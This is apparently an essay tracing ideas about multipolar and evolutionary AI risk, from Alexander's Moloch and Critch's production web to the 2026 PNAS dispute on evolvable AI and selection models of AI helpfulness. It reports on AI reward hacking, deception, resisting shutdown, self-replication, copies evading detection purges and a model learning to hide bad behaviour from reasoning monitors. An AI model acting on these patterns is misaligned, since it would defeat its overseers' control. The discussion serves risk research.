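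Yudkowsky also said which outcomes would count against him. He thought it unlikely, though possible, that programmers would bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI doing most of the improving. Something like this has happened in software, where METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. He thought no AI would then keep improving smoothly, with no explosion, past the level of very able humans. AI has only begun to reach the range of ability where that prediction could fail.

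Hanson's view of how AIs would treat people has been tested even less. AI systems do not yet depend on property rights for protection from one another, so nobody knows whether they would preserve such institutions or whether those institutions would protect humans. His case against a runaway leader also depends on information getting out. Public scores cover only the models outsiders can test, so a company that used an unreleased system to build the next one could widen its lead for some time before those scores showed it.

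## 2014 to 2023: risks from many actors with no single culprit

In July 2014, the month Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander wrote an essay about disasters that nobody wants and nobody can stop. Over the next nine years, other writers shifted attention from one powerful AI to systems of companies, states and machines. Alexander was a psychiatrist, and the others included a law professor, two political scientists and a former stock trader.

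### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) used the name of a devouring god from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* for whatever drives people into arrangements that they all hate. He thought that imagining this force as a demon helped readers notice that nobody was in charge. He called many of these arrangements multipolar traps, and his 14 examples included arms races, sweatshops and unreliable science.

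One of Alexander's examples resembles Bostrom's argument that selection could eliminate art and play. Once rats have filled an island, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the others, until no rat makes art. Alexander thought that fierce competition strips companies of every aim except profit in the same way. Spare resources, physical limits and agreements between competitors can slow the process, but he expected technology to use up the resources and overcome the limits.

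Alexander's essay ended by recommending a singleton as the remedy for the harm done by many competing actors. He wanted humanity to install a "Gardener" over the universe that would optimise for human values, and he took Bostrom's book to show that this was within reach.

Alexander also described a monarch as someone who has won every competition and so escapes the incentives of competing. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith had argued in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that rulers still face those incentives, because they have to keep rewarding generals and officials who might otherwise change sides. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objected that Alexander seemed to assume complete selfishness, and that his pessimism weakens if people are only 95% selfish.

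Researchers can now use language models to test part of the argument. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. This fits Alexander's claim that competition erodes whatever it does not reward. However, real sellers also need to keep returning customers and obey laws on false advertising, and a simulation is poor evidence of how far those pressures would restrain the models.

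### Contracts with gaps

The next step came from law and economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared the instructions people give an AI with the contracts they make with one another. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield held posts in law and economics at the University of Southern California. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what it does. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

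An economist would compare the boat to an employee with a badly written contract. A complete contract would fix the payment for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, describe it clearly or prove to a court that it arose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that faulty reward functions are as normal as incomplete contracts, and that developers should plan for them.

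One of their lessons comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied jobs made up of several tasks. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a flat salary. Similarly, a developer who can measure how fast a self-driving car travels, but not how well it cooperates with other drivers, may need to reward speed less.

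Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over. A human mover would walk round the vase even if the contract didn't cover it, because custom, the courts, the mover's reputation and shame supply the missing term. They conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would need similar support from outside the reward function. They did not want developers to install a fixed list of norms, since the right action may depend on whether the boxes hold urgent medical equipment or the vase is sacred.

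This brought courts and customs into a problem that had mostly concerned a machine and its designer. But the human mover knows the norms and has something to lose by breaking them, while a machine might predict a court's verdict perfectly and still have no reason to act on it.

### Harm without a culprit

Drexler, the nanotechnology engineer, doubted that there would be a lone agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would help build better ones, so AI research could speed up without any single system rewriting itself or having long-term goals. The usual objection is that customers will pay for systems that act on their own, because having a person approve each step slows the work. The leading models are also generalists, which counts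 against his picture of narrow services, although companies do rent them out as services.

Most discussion of AI risk dealt with accidents or misuse, which directs attention to whoever made the last mistake. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named the wider problem structural risk, which comes from the situation a technology creates. For example, better sensors and data analysis might let one nuclear power find another's missile submarines. The software has worked as intended and nobody has attacked anyone, but the submarines' owner can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so it has a reason to fire early in a crisis. This is close to the security dilemma, which political scientists had studied for decades.

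Paul Christiano, who trained in mathematics and computer science, reached a similar conclusion from machine learning. In the first half of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described a failure with no sudden takeover, in which machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as less reported crime, than goals they cannot, such as actual safety. Institutions get good numbers while people gradually lose the ability to steer them. This is the same problem as the teachers' test scores, but it affects a whole society. The second half adds systems that have learned to seek influence and that fail together during a crisis. Christiano kept something like Omohundro's power-seeking machine, but he imagined many such machines in a society that already depended on them.

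### From one owner to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger tried to turn these concerns into research problems for computer scientists. Krueger worked on machine learning. Critch had been an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street and a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded.

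Critch and Krueger treated the use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of people who delegate a task and the number of systems that receive it. A united institution can count as one person. One owner with one system is single/single delegation, and many owners with many systems is multi/multi. Most technical safety work had dealt with the single/single case, but Critch and Krueger thought such arrangements would not last. They expected outsiders to demand a share in any powerful system, and thought its creators might quarrel over how to use it. They also expected the creators to want to sell copies and rivals to build their own systems.

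People might manage multi/multi delegation without new technical tools. Countries reached an agreement on CFCs just 14 years after scientists discovered the danger, and a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy governs the internet's protocols. But on 6 May 2010 competing firms' trading programs interacted in a way nobody had planned, and US share prices collapsed within minutes. Critch and Krueger argued that researchers should prepare solutions before the world needed them, though they did not predict which precedent AI would follow.

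"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) called AI *prepotent* if it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. Prepotent AI need not be a single system, or as intelligent as a person. In one scenario, a company deploys a system that lacks some crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The combination becomes prepotent although neither group built it. In another scenario, automated companies learn to sustain an economy without people, who then have no bargaining power.

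Critch and Krueger argued that humans could not survive in most possible future states of the Earth, so a prepotent system that nobody has made safe will probably produce a fatal one. This treats the outcome as something like a random draw. But an economy that grew out of one serving people would start from conditions that suit them, so the argument also needs a reason to expect the economy to move away from those conditions.

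### The production web

Critch attempted an explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. When a group walks to a restaurant, the person in front may change and somebody may wander off, yet the group still arrives. Critch thought competitive pressure to produce could work like this. His first story has seven main steps:

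1. Researchers publish a method that combines language with planning, and rival companies use it to sell software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the pressure to adopt it grows.
3. Heavily automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else.
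4. Most of their human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The companies replace slow human-run banks with digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.
5. Nobody can build a legal case against the companies, because antitrust law asks whether consumers suffer, and consumers are doing well.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and cannot shut them down.
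7. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not.

People die out in every version. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.

The list leaves out an important decision, which Critch described when readers pressed him. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the software's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without meeting. The software may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage. On Critch's account, each system follows its owner's instructions,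 and the harm comes from the owners' failure to reach an agreement with one another.

Christiano disagreed. He thought a system that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment. An aligned company, he argued, would explain the danger to its board. If oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing oxygen for people as others put into supplying factories. Shulman added that a handful of governments had enough power to force a slowdown and would use it if trustworthy AI advisers told them they were about to die.

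The plausibility of Critch's story depends largely on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. In an example adapted from Christiano, investors reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If growth rates are proportional to reinvestment, this investor's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold. But if waiting for human approval cut the investor's growth rate to half that of the economy, the investor's wealth would grow only 100-fold over the same period, and the share would fall by 99%. Providing for people may slow growth much less than waiting for their approval. Critch's story is therefore most plausible where speed brings a large advantage and no government can make all the competitors slow down together.

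In the same exchange, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a race between two or more cultures that ends in human extinction this century, and at most about 3% to a world takeover by one power. These are personal judgements, but they reverse the emphasis of the debate before 2014.

### Cooperation and accountability

Critch wanted more research on how AI systems and their owners might bargain. Dafoe and a group of researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already published a programme for such research, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in December 2020. They wanted AI systems that could understand others, communicate, make credible commitments and support institutions. Most of the group came from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

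One objection to this programme is that people with aligned AI systems could simply ask them to work out how to cooperate. This objection assumes the systems will be good enough at that before their owners get into a dangerous conflict. Dafoe and colleagues recognised that better cooperation can also do harm, since machines that cooperate well might collude against everyone else.

Critch then wrote *TASRA* (2023) with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The paper adapts the fault tree, a safety engineering method that divides possible failures into branches so as to leave none out. Critch and Russell acknowledged that a complete list can still be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their own tree sorts risks into six types according to whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as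 a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

The type called diffusion of responsibility covers harms for which nobody in particular is mainly responsible. One example is the production web, and another is a smaller story about hiring. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether each applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to live. Police use the same algorithm, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests lead it to rate unemployed people as even more likely to be arrested.

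Critch and Russell compared regulation to keeping lead out of food. One meal may contain too little lead for anybody to notice, but the harm builds up over many meals, so a regulator has to test the food supply. They wanted institutions that could observe how computing systems interact around the world, as well as audits of individual companies.

### The dispute over foundations

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the whole field of existential risk studies. Cremer had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp, who had a doctorate in international relations, worked at the Cambridge centre. The later book version of their critique, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. This approach rested on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose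 whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

Cremer and Kemp objected most to the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition included any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that standard, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, equal life without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubted that most people would put the two in the same class. They wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

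Cremer and Kemp also criticised the field's methods. Like researchers of the third wave, they wanted to study a society's vulnerability, whereas techno-utopian writers mostly examined hazards one by one. They thought these writers were too quick to assume that nobody can stop a technology, and cited a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on weather warfare. They also worried that fear of extinction could justify oppressive measures, such as the worldwide surveillance Bostrom had discussed in 2019. Their remedies included citizens' assemblies and a wider range of researchers.

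Cremer and Kemp's evidence that this approach dominated is uneven. In May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. They called the comparison imperfect, and the age of the papers explains much of the gap. Bostrom's papers had each averaged about 39 citations a year, against eight for the newer paper, which is a ratio of about five to one instead of 44 to one. Citation counts also include citations by people who disagree with a paper.

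Consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, is a minority view among philosophers. In one survey 23.6% favoured it, but that figure does not show how many risk researchers hold the view. Cremer and Kemp stated that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels, but gave no count. Their evidence about money is more direct. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

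Some of the philosophers they criticised had already argued that concern about extinction does not require these beliefs. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also appealed to the interests of people alive now, to what we owe past generations, and to civilisational virtues such as prudence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that even strong longtermism holds under many departures from total utilitarianism.

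Shulman offered an argument that does not depend on valuing future generations. If the US government will pay $4 million to save a life, saving 330 million Americans is worth about $1,300 trillion. Lowering the risk of their deaths by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth over a trillion dollars.

Cremer and Kemp accepted that many moral theories oppose extinction, but denied that this supports strong longtermism. The distinction matters less for AI, because someone who rejects all three beliefs can still fear a machine that might kill everyone. These replies do not address the complaint about methods. In *Afterword*, Beard (2023) gave a milder history in which the field's shared assumptions had already weakened during the second of its three waves.

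The case for a wider range of researchers relies partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that their theorem has little mathematical content and does not support that conclusion about real groups. Even in the model, the benefit comes from searching for solutions in different ways, and people with different degrees may still search in the same way.

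### How the other disciplines came in

Critch also worried about a gap between disciplines. In his 2021 post he wrote that social scientists and people in the humanities were doing most of the work on agent-agnostic processes in existential risk, and that they barely overlapped with technical researchers. His own list of earlier successes is more mixed and includes Alexander and Yudkowsky as well as Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield.

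The social science that did reach technical researchers usually came through a more formal subject. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1985 that economic life is embedded in social relations, and his work entered the alignment literature through the law and economics of contracts. Ostrom's work on commons reached DeepMind through game theory. In 2017 Julien Pérolat, Joel Leibo and colleagues there cited her research on how people share fisheries and irrigation systems, but they studied programs harvesting apples in a small simulated world.

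Critch said he had only recently learned of the sociological concept of a field, which explains people's behaviour by the structure around them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had advised him and posted as tkgilbert, suggested asking whether a market has monopolies, captured regulators or unions. The production-web stories include regulators but no unions, and the workers accept their retirement packages without a strike, which a labour historian would probably have found the least believable step.

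Ecology mostly supplied comparisons. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* borrowed the farming term "monoculture" to describe many similar AI agents making the same mistake at once, so their error looks like agreement. The Australian government has funded the institute's work on such systems, including *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

Critch and Russell compared automated industries to algal blooms, which grow without human help and sometimes poison swimmers. They also compared humans who depend on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and have to protect the trees. Biologists have studied this partnership since the 1960s, including what each side gains and what happens when one side cheats, but Critch and Russell used it only to illustrate dependence.

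## 1991 to 2026: evolutionary biology and ecology applied to AI systems

Evolutionary arguments about machines are much older than comparisons with algae and ants. Samuel Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after moving to New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-replicating machines. In 1863 he traced the ancestry of machines back to the lever, the wedge and the pulley in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He expected people to end up in the position of horses and dogs, and thought machines would treat them kindly because machines would still need them. He nevertheless recommended destroying every machine immediately.

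Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, gave the argument a recognisably modern form in *Artificial Life* (1991). They expected self-reproducing programs to evolve extremely fast because the programs' reproduction would be partly under conscious control. A program could pass on improvements it had acquired, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had thought animals did. Such programs would need people at first, but this partnership could give way to systems that modified themselves and escaped human direction. They thought the effects could exceed those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, and wanted people to start shaping the new organisms immediately.

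Thomas Ray, a tropical forest ecologist, was meanwhile running such programs in a system called Tierra. Kelly (1994), in *Out of Control*, recounts that Ray began with a self-copying program of 80 bytes, the shortest he could write, and hoped evolution might trim it to 75. He left the system running overnight, and by morning a 22-byte version had evolved. Tierra also produced parasites, which copied themselves using other programs' code, and hosts that resisted them.

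### One machine or a population

Hanson and Bostrom had both applied selection to uploads, but writers on AI risk seldom applied it to the programs that people were actually writing. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry finds this strange. He thinks instrumental convergence is a weak and speculative argument, whereas natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

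The most likely explanation is that these writers were thinking about a single machine. Selection needs a population of competing variants, and an AI that rewrites its own code and quickly overtakes everyone else soon has no competitors. Omohundro derived an AI's drives from what a rational agent would choose, so his argument did not depend on the AI having evolved. Yudkowsky had argued in 2004 that noticeable selection requires frequent deaths and many generations, and a sudden takeoff might be over before either had happened.

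Artificial life also looked harmless in the 1990s, because Ray's organisms could run only inside the simulated computer he had built for them. An evolutionary account of AI had few real systems to describe until companies began running thousands of copies of language models that competed for users.

### Do today's models meet the conditions?

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of the traits they pass on.

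Today's AI systems vary because developers train models with different weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and users give the same model different instructions and tools.

They also inherit traits, though unevenly. A copy of a model is identical to the original, and a fine-tuned version starts from its parent's weights. A model trained on another's outputs picks up some of that model's behaviour. A new flagship trained from scratch inherits much less, mainly data, code and methods. Traits can also come from outside the parent line. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares an AI that finds and incorporates useful code to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from quite different bacteria.

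Some variants also leave more copies than others, because companies run more copies of models that customers like and retire those they don't. Cost, accuracy and politeness all affect the choice. All three conditions therefore hold, but they also hold for plants and animals that people breed, such as wheat and dachshunds.

One objection to applying evolutionary theory to AI systems is that people still do most of the copying. Butler answered it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) by pointing out that nobody says red clover cannot reproduce just because it needs a bumblebee. That is a good answer to whether selection can occur at all, but an AI company can decide what traits its next models should have, which a bee cannot do for clover.

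Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more demanding check of whether a system can create new instances by itself, keep inherited changes, generate variation, come under selection pressure and act on the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts or robots. Many deployed agents have several of these properties. The ability to create new instances matters most, because it would let a lineage continue after people had stopped choosing it. Companies would also have to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memory and tools.

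### Hendrycks and the breeders

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. His argument began with competition between companies and between armies, which was already a familiar structural risk. Organisations that delegate more decisions to AI outperform those that delegate less, and they copy whichever agents work best. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better. Over many short generations, he argued, the agents that spread will be those that deceive, gain power and resist being switched off.

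Hendrycks also thought that the forces that make animals and people cooperate might not make AIs cooperate with us. Relatives help one another because they share genes, and strangers trade favours because each has something to offer. An AI shares no genes with us and might eventually need nothing from us.

He called behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI that takes somebody's job can count as selfish under this definition, as would a washing machine that put laundresses out of work. The word therefore covers both ordinary automation and an AI takeover, and showing that selection favours automation does not show that it favours a takeover.

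Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection by people resembles breeding. Dogs evolved under selection, but breeders kept aggressive dogs from having puppies. Companies, customers and regulators likewise prefer obedient and helpful AI, sometimes to the point of flattery. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision, but deny that market competition already amounts to this.

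Boudry judges whether a species is domesticated by who controls its reproduction, and in an essay for Human Progress he concludes that house cats are only partly domesticated. Biologists disagree about that test. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships with humans than human control alone. Dogs, for example, may descend from wolves that scavenged around human camps long before anyone bred them. If so, a human environment can make a species tamer without anyone controlling its breeding. This is reassuring about AI, but it also means that friendliness is poor evidence that somebody is in control.

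### The exchange in PNAS

Biologists made a substantial contribution to the dispute in April 2026, when PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Evolvable AI*, a long article by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is one of the two biologists who founded the theory of major evolutionary transitions. *Evolvable AI* uses the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

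They think breeding may fail with AI. A farmer who selects cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the danger does not depend on superhuman intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without having a brain.

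Their other main argument, drawn from antibiotic resistance, is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose one rogue copy in 1,000 can evade detection, and a purge deletes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The evasive share rises from 0.1% to about a third, and a second purge raises it above 99%. But the two purges leave only about one in 4,000 of the original copies, so defenders can still win if they delete the survivors before they multiply. Müller and colleagues conclude that people need complete, centralised control of AI reproduction.

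Boudry answered that we have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability without making them harder to control. The example is as weak here as it was against Omohundro because, unlike a chess program, an agent that writes software and manages cloud accounts needs to know about computers and the people who run them.

Boudry's point about who does the selecting is stronger. Müller and colleagues had argued that hobbyists, customers and criminals all shape models that anyone can copy, so the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replied that thousands of farmers with different tastes also shaped medieval crops, and they were still breeders. Variety among breeders may even prevent one dangerous type from dominating everywhere. He is also unconvinced by the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents modify themselves and produce successors, because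 people chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce.

In July, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, titled "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had replicated without being explicitly told to, or had copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that these abilities did not evolve, but thought such abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

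The reply also pointed out that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, which makes rare disasters hard to find. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders managed well enough without knowing anything about genes. However, a developer's mistake can be present in every copy of a model from the first day, while a dog breeder's affects one litter.

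Boudry's deeper objection is that a deployed language model has no evolutionary stake in deceiving people. A moth whose wings mimic a predator's eyes does, because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. He adds that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. But he overlooks selection during training, which can produce deception without a history of survival like the moth's if a test rewards the wrong thing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised bad behaviour that appeared in a model's written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to conceal the behaviour instead of giving it up.

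The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks somebody will probably release one eventually. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a final defeat for humanity. Their main empirical disagreement is over how long people will remain effective breeders of AI systems.

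### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which 20 AI agents received multiplication problems over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared, and a model created replacements by rewriting the prompts of successful agents. Nobody told the agents or the model that rewrote their prompts how the market worked.

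Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other market accuracy did not matter, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent produced cost one unit. Agents in that market at first used an average of 309 tokens per problem, which would bankrupt them in five rounds.

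| Average over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody had selected against it directly. A model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Prompts in that market came to contain lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. When agents were removed at random instead, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, so the rewriting alone cannot explain the fall, although with only ten runs the rise could be chance.

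This was breeding by Boudry's test, because the researchers set the rules of reproduction. The experiment therefore supports Müller and colleagues on one point, that a breeder can get an unwanted trait because it is linked to a wanted one. Plant and animal breeders have struggled with such linked traits for generations. But the agents did not learn to escape or seek power, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link they already knew about. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten, so the effect is more worrying where nobody checks the work.

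*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with the inheritance of acquired traits and with agents that direct their own changes. It concludes that if a test rewards the wrong behaviour, more capable systems may reach that behaviour sooner without correcting the mistake.

### Ecological ideas that do some work

Ecologists call a relationship between two populations a mutualism if both gain from it. Such relationships need something to stop one partner from taking the benefit and giving nothing back. Soybeans house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some of the bacteria with air that contained almost no nitrogen, so they could not supply it to the plants. Those bacteria reproduced less, apparently because the plants cut their oxygen supply. This raises the question of whether people can reward the AI systems that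 help them and withhold rewards from the rest.

In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings and so change which traits do well there. When beavers build dams, selection then favours beavers suited to ponds. A company that reorganises its records and procedures around AI agents may similarly create an environment in which the next agent does better than a new employee. Researchers could measure this, for example by estimating how long a firm would take to return to human staff.

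The idea also exposes a gap in the proposed remedies. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a simulation in which simple units undergo selection without reproducing. Units that modify their surroundings strongly enough can prevail over competitors that would otherwise last longer. The simulation is not about AI, but if the result carries over, a ban on self-copying agents would not affect an AI service that survives because its customers have rebuilt their work around it.

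The comparison with invasive species, which TechRadar used in the headline *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, is mostly an analogy. Biologists who study invasions use a species' climate, enemies and record elsewhere to predict where it will spread, but no one has comparable measurements for AI.

Invasion biology, however, weakens one of Boudry's reassurances. He argues that parasites almost never kill off their hosts and that predators rarely kill off their prey. This is a reasonable generalisation about species that evolved together, but it fails more often for species that did not. Brown tree snakes reached Guam after the Second World War and eliminated most of its native forest birds. A fungus that people spread around the world has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction, according to a 2019 assessment led by Ben Scheele. A feral AI would be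 similarly new to humans. Boudry mentions the large animals that early humans wiped out, but answers that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones.

### A merger instead of a contest

Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could bring a new major transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Many major transitions in evolution occurred when separate organisms joined to form a larger one. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They now reproduce only inside cells, and most of their original genes have moved to the nucleus or disappeared.

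Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, apply this history to people and machines. They argue that growing mutual dependence could turn humans and AI into an integrated individual, with selection acting on the combination, though they call the question speculative. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even such an individual would need further organisation before it counted as a single mind.

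According to the theory, selection acts on a group as a whole only if such groups vary, reproduce and pass on their differences as units. A family may rely on an AI assistant, but its children do not inherit that assistant as they inherit mitochondria, and they can switch to a competitor's. Human–AI groups such as firms come closer to meeting these conditions, since they compete and copy one another's methods. At present people and AI systems reproduce separately, so their interests can diverge.

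### Helpfulness as insurance

The most detailed mathematical treatment comes from finance, in a November 2026 paper by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's business school. They revisit Butler's guess that machines would be kind because they depended on us, and conclude that dependence is not enough. Suppose a system helps people with resources it could have used to copy itself. If all AI systems gain equally from a prosperous human population, its rivals get the same benefit without giving up any copies, so selection works against helping.

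Lo and Zhao found a solution to this problem. Copies of one model share weights, data and hardware, so a flaw, a power shortage or a deliberate shutdown can stop all of them at once, and somebody then has to restore them. People may choose to restore the copies that helped them, much as soybeans reward the bacteria that fix nitrogen for them. If they do, being helpful puts a copy at a disadvantage in ordinary times but improves its chance of being restored after a disaster.

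This illustration simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. In normal periods, which make up 80% of the time, a self-directed copy leaves three offspring and a helpful one leaves two. During failures, the other 20%, people restore only the helpful copies, which leave one offspring each, while self-directed copies leave none.

Let *f* be the helpful share of a lineage, which its descendants inherit. The lineage multiplies by 3 − *f* in a normal period and by *f* in a failure. Because growth compounds, the long-run winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

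0.8 ln(3 − *f*) + 0.2 ln *f*

This is greatest when 0.8/(3 − *f*) = 0.2/*f*, which gives *f* = 0.6. The table shows how many copies descend from each original copy after ten periods, two of which are failures.

| Helpful share | Copies after ten periods |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 30% | 254 |
| 60% | 396 |
| 100% | 256 |

A self-directed copy leaves 2.4 offspring on average, compared with 1.8 for a helpful one, but a lineage made up entirely of self-directed copies dies out at the first failure. An investor who puts everything into the asset with the highest average return can go bankrupt for the same reason.

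The insurance loses its value if people restore the wrong copies. If they restore every helpful copy but also a fraction *e* of the self-directed ones by mistake, the best helpful share becomes 0.6 − 0.8*e*/(1 − *e*). That share falls to 40% when *e* is one in five and to zero when it is three in seven. In Lo and Zhao's own version, people also fail to restore helpful copies at the same rate, and the share reaches zero at three in ten. These thresholds quantify the dispute in PNAS between Boudry, who trusts the breeders' judgement, and Müller and colleagues, who do not.

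The insurance also loses its value if an AI lineage can restore itself. In the illustration, helpfulness disappears once self-repair is three-quarters as effective as human help. In an example from Lo and Zhao, where failures are rarer (2% of periods) and helping uses a tenth of a system's resources, that threshold is only about a fifth, however well people judge. Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect, because each gets a smaller share of the repairs people can carry out.

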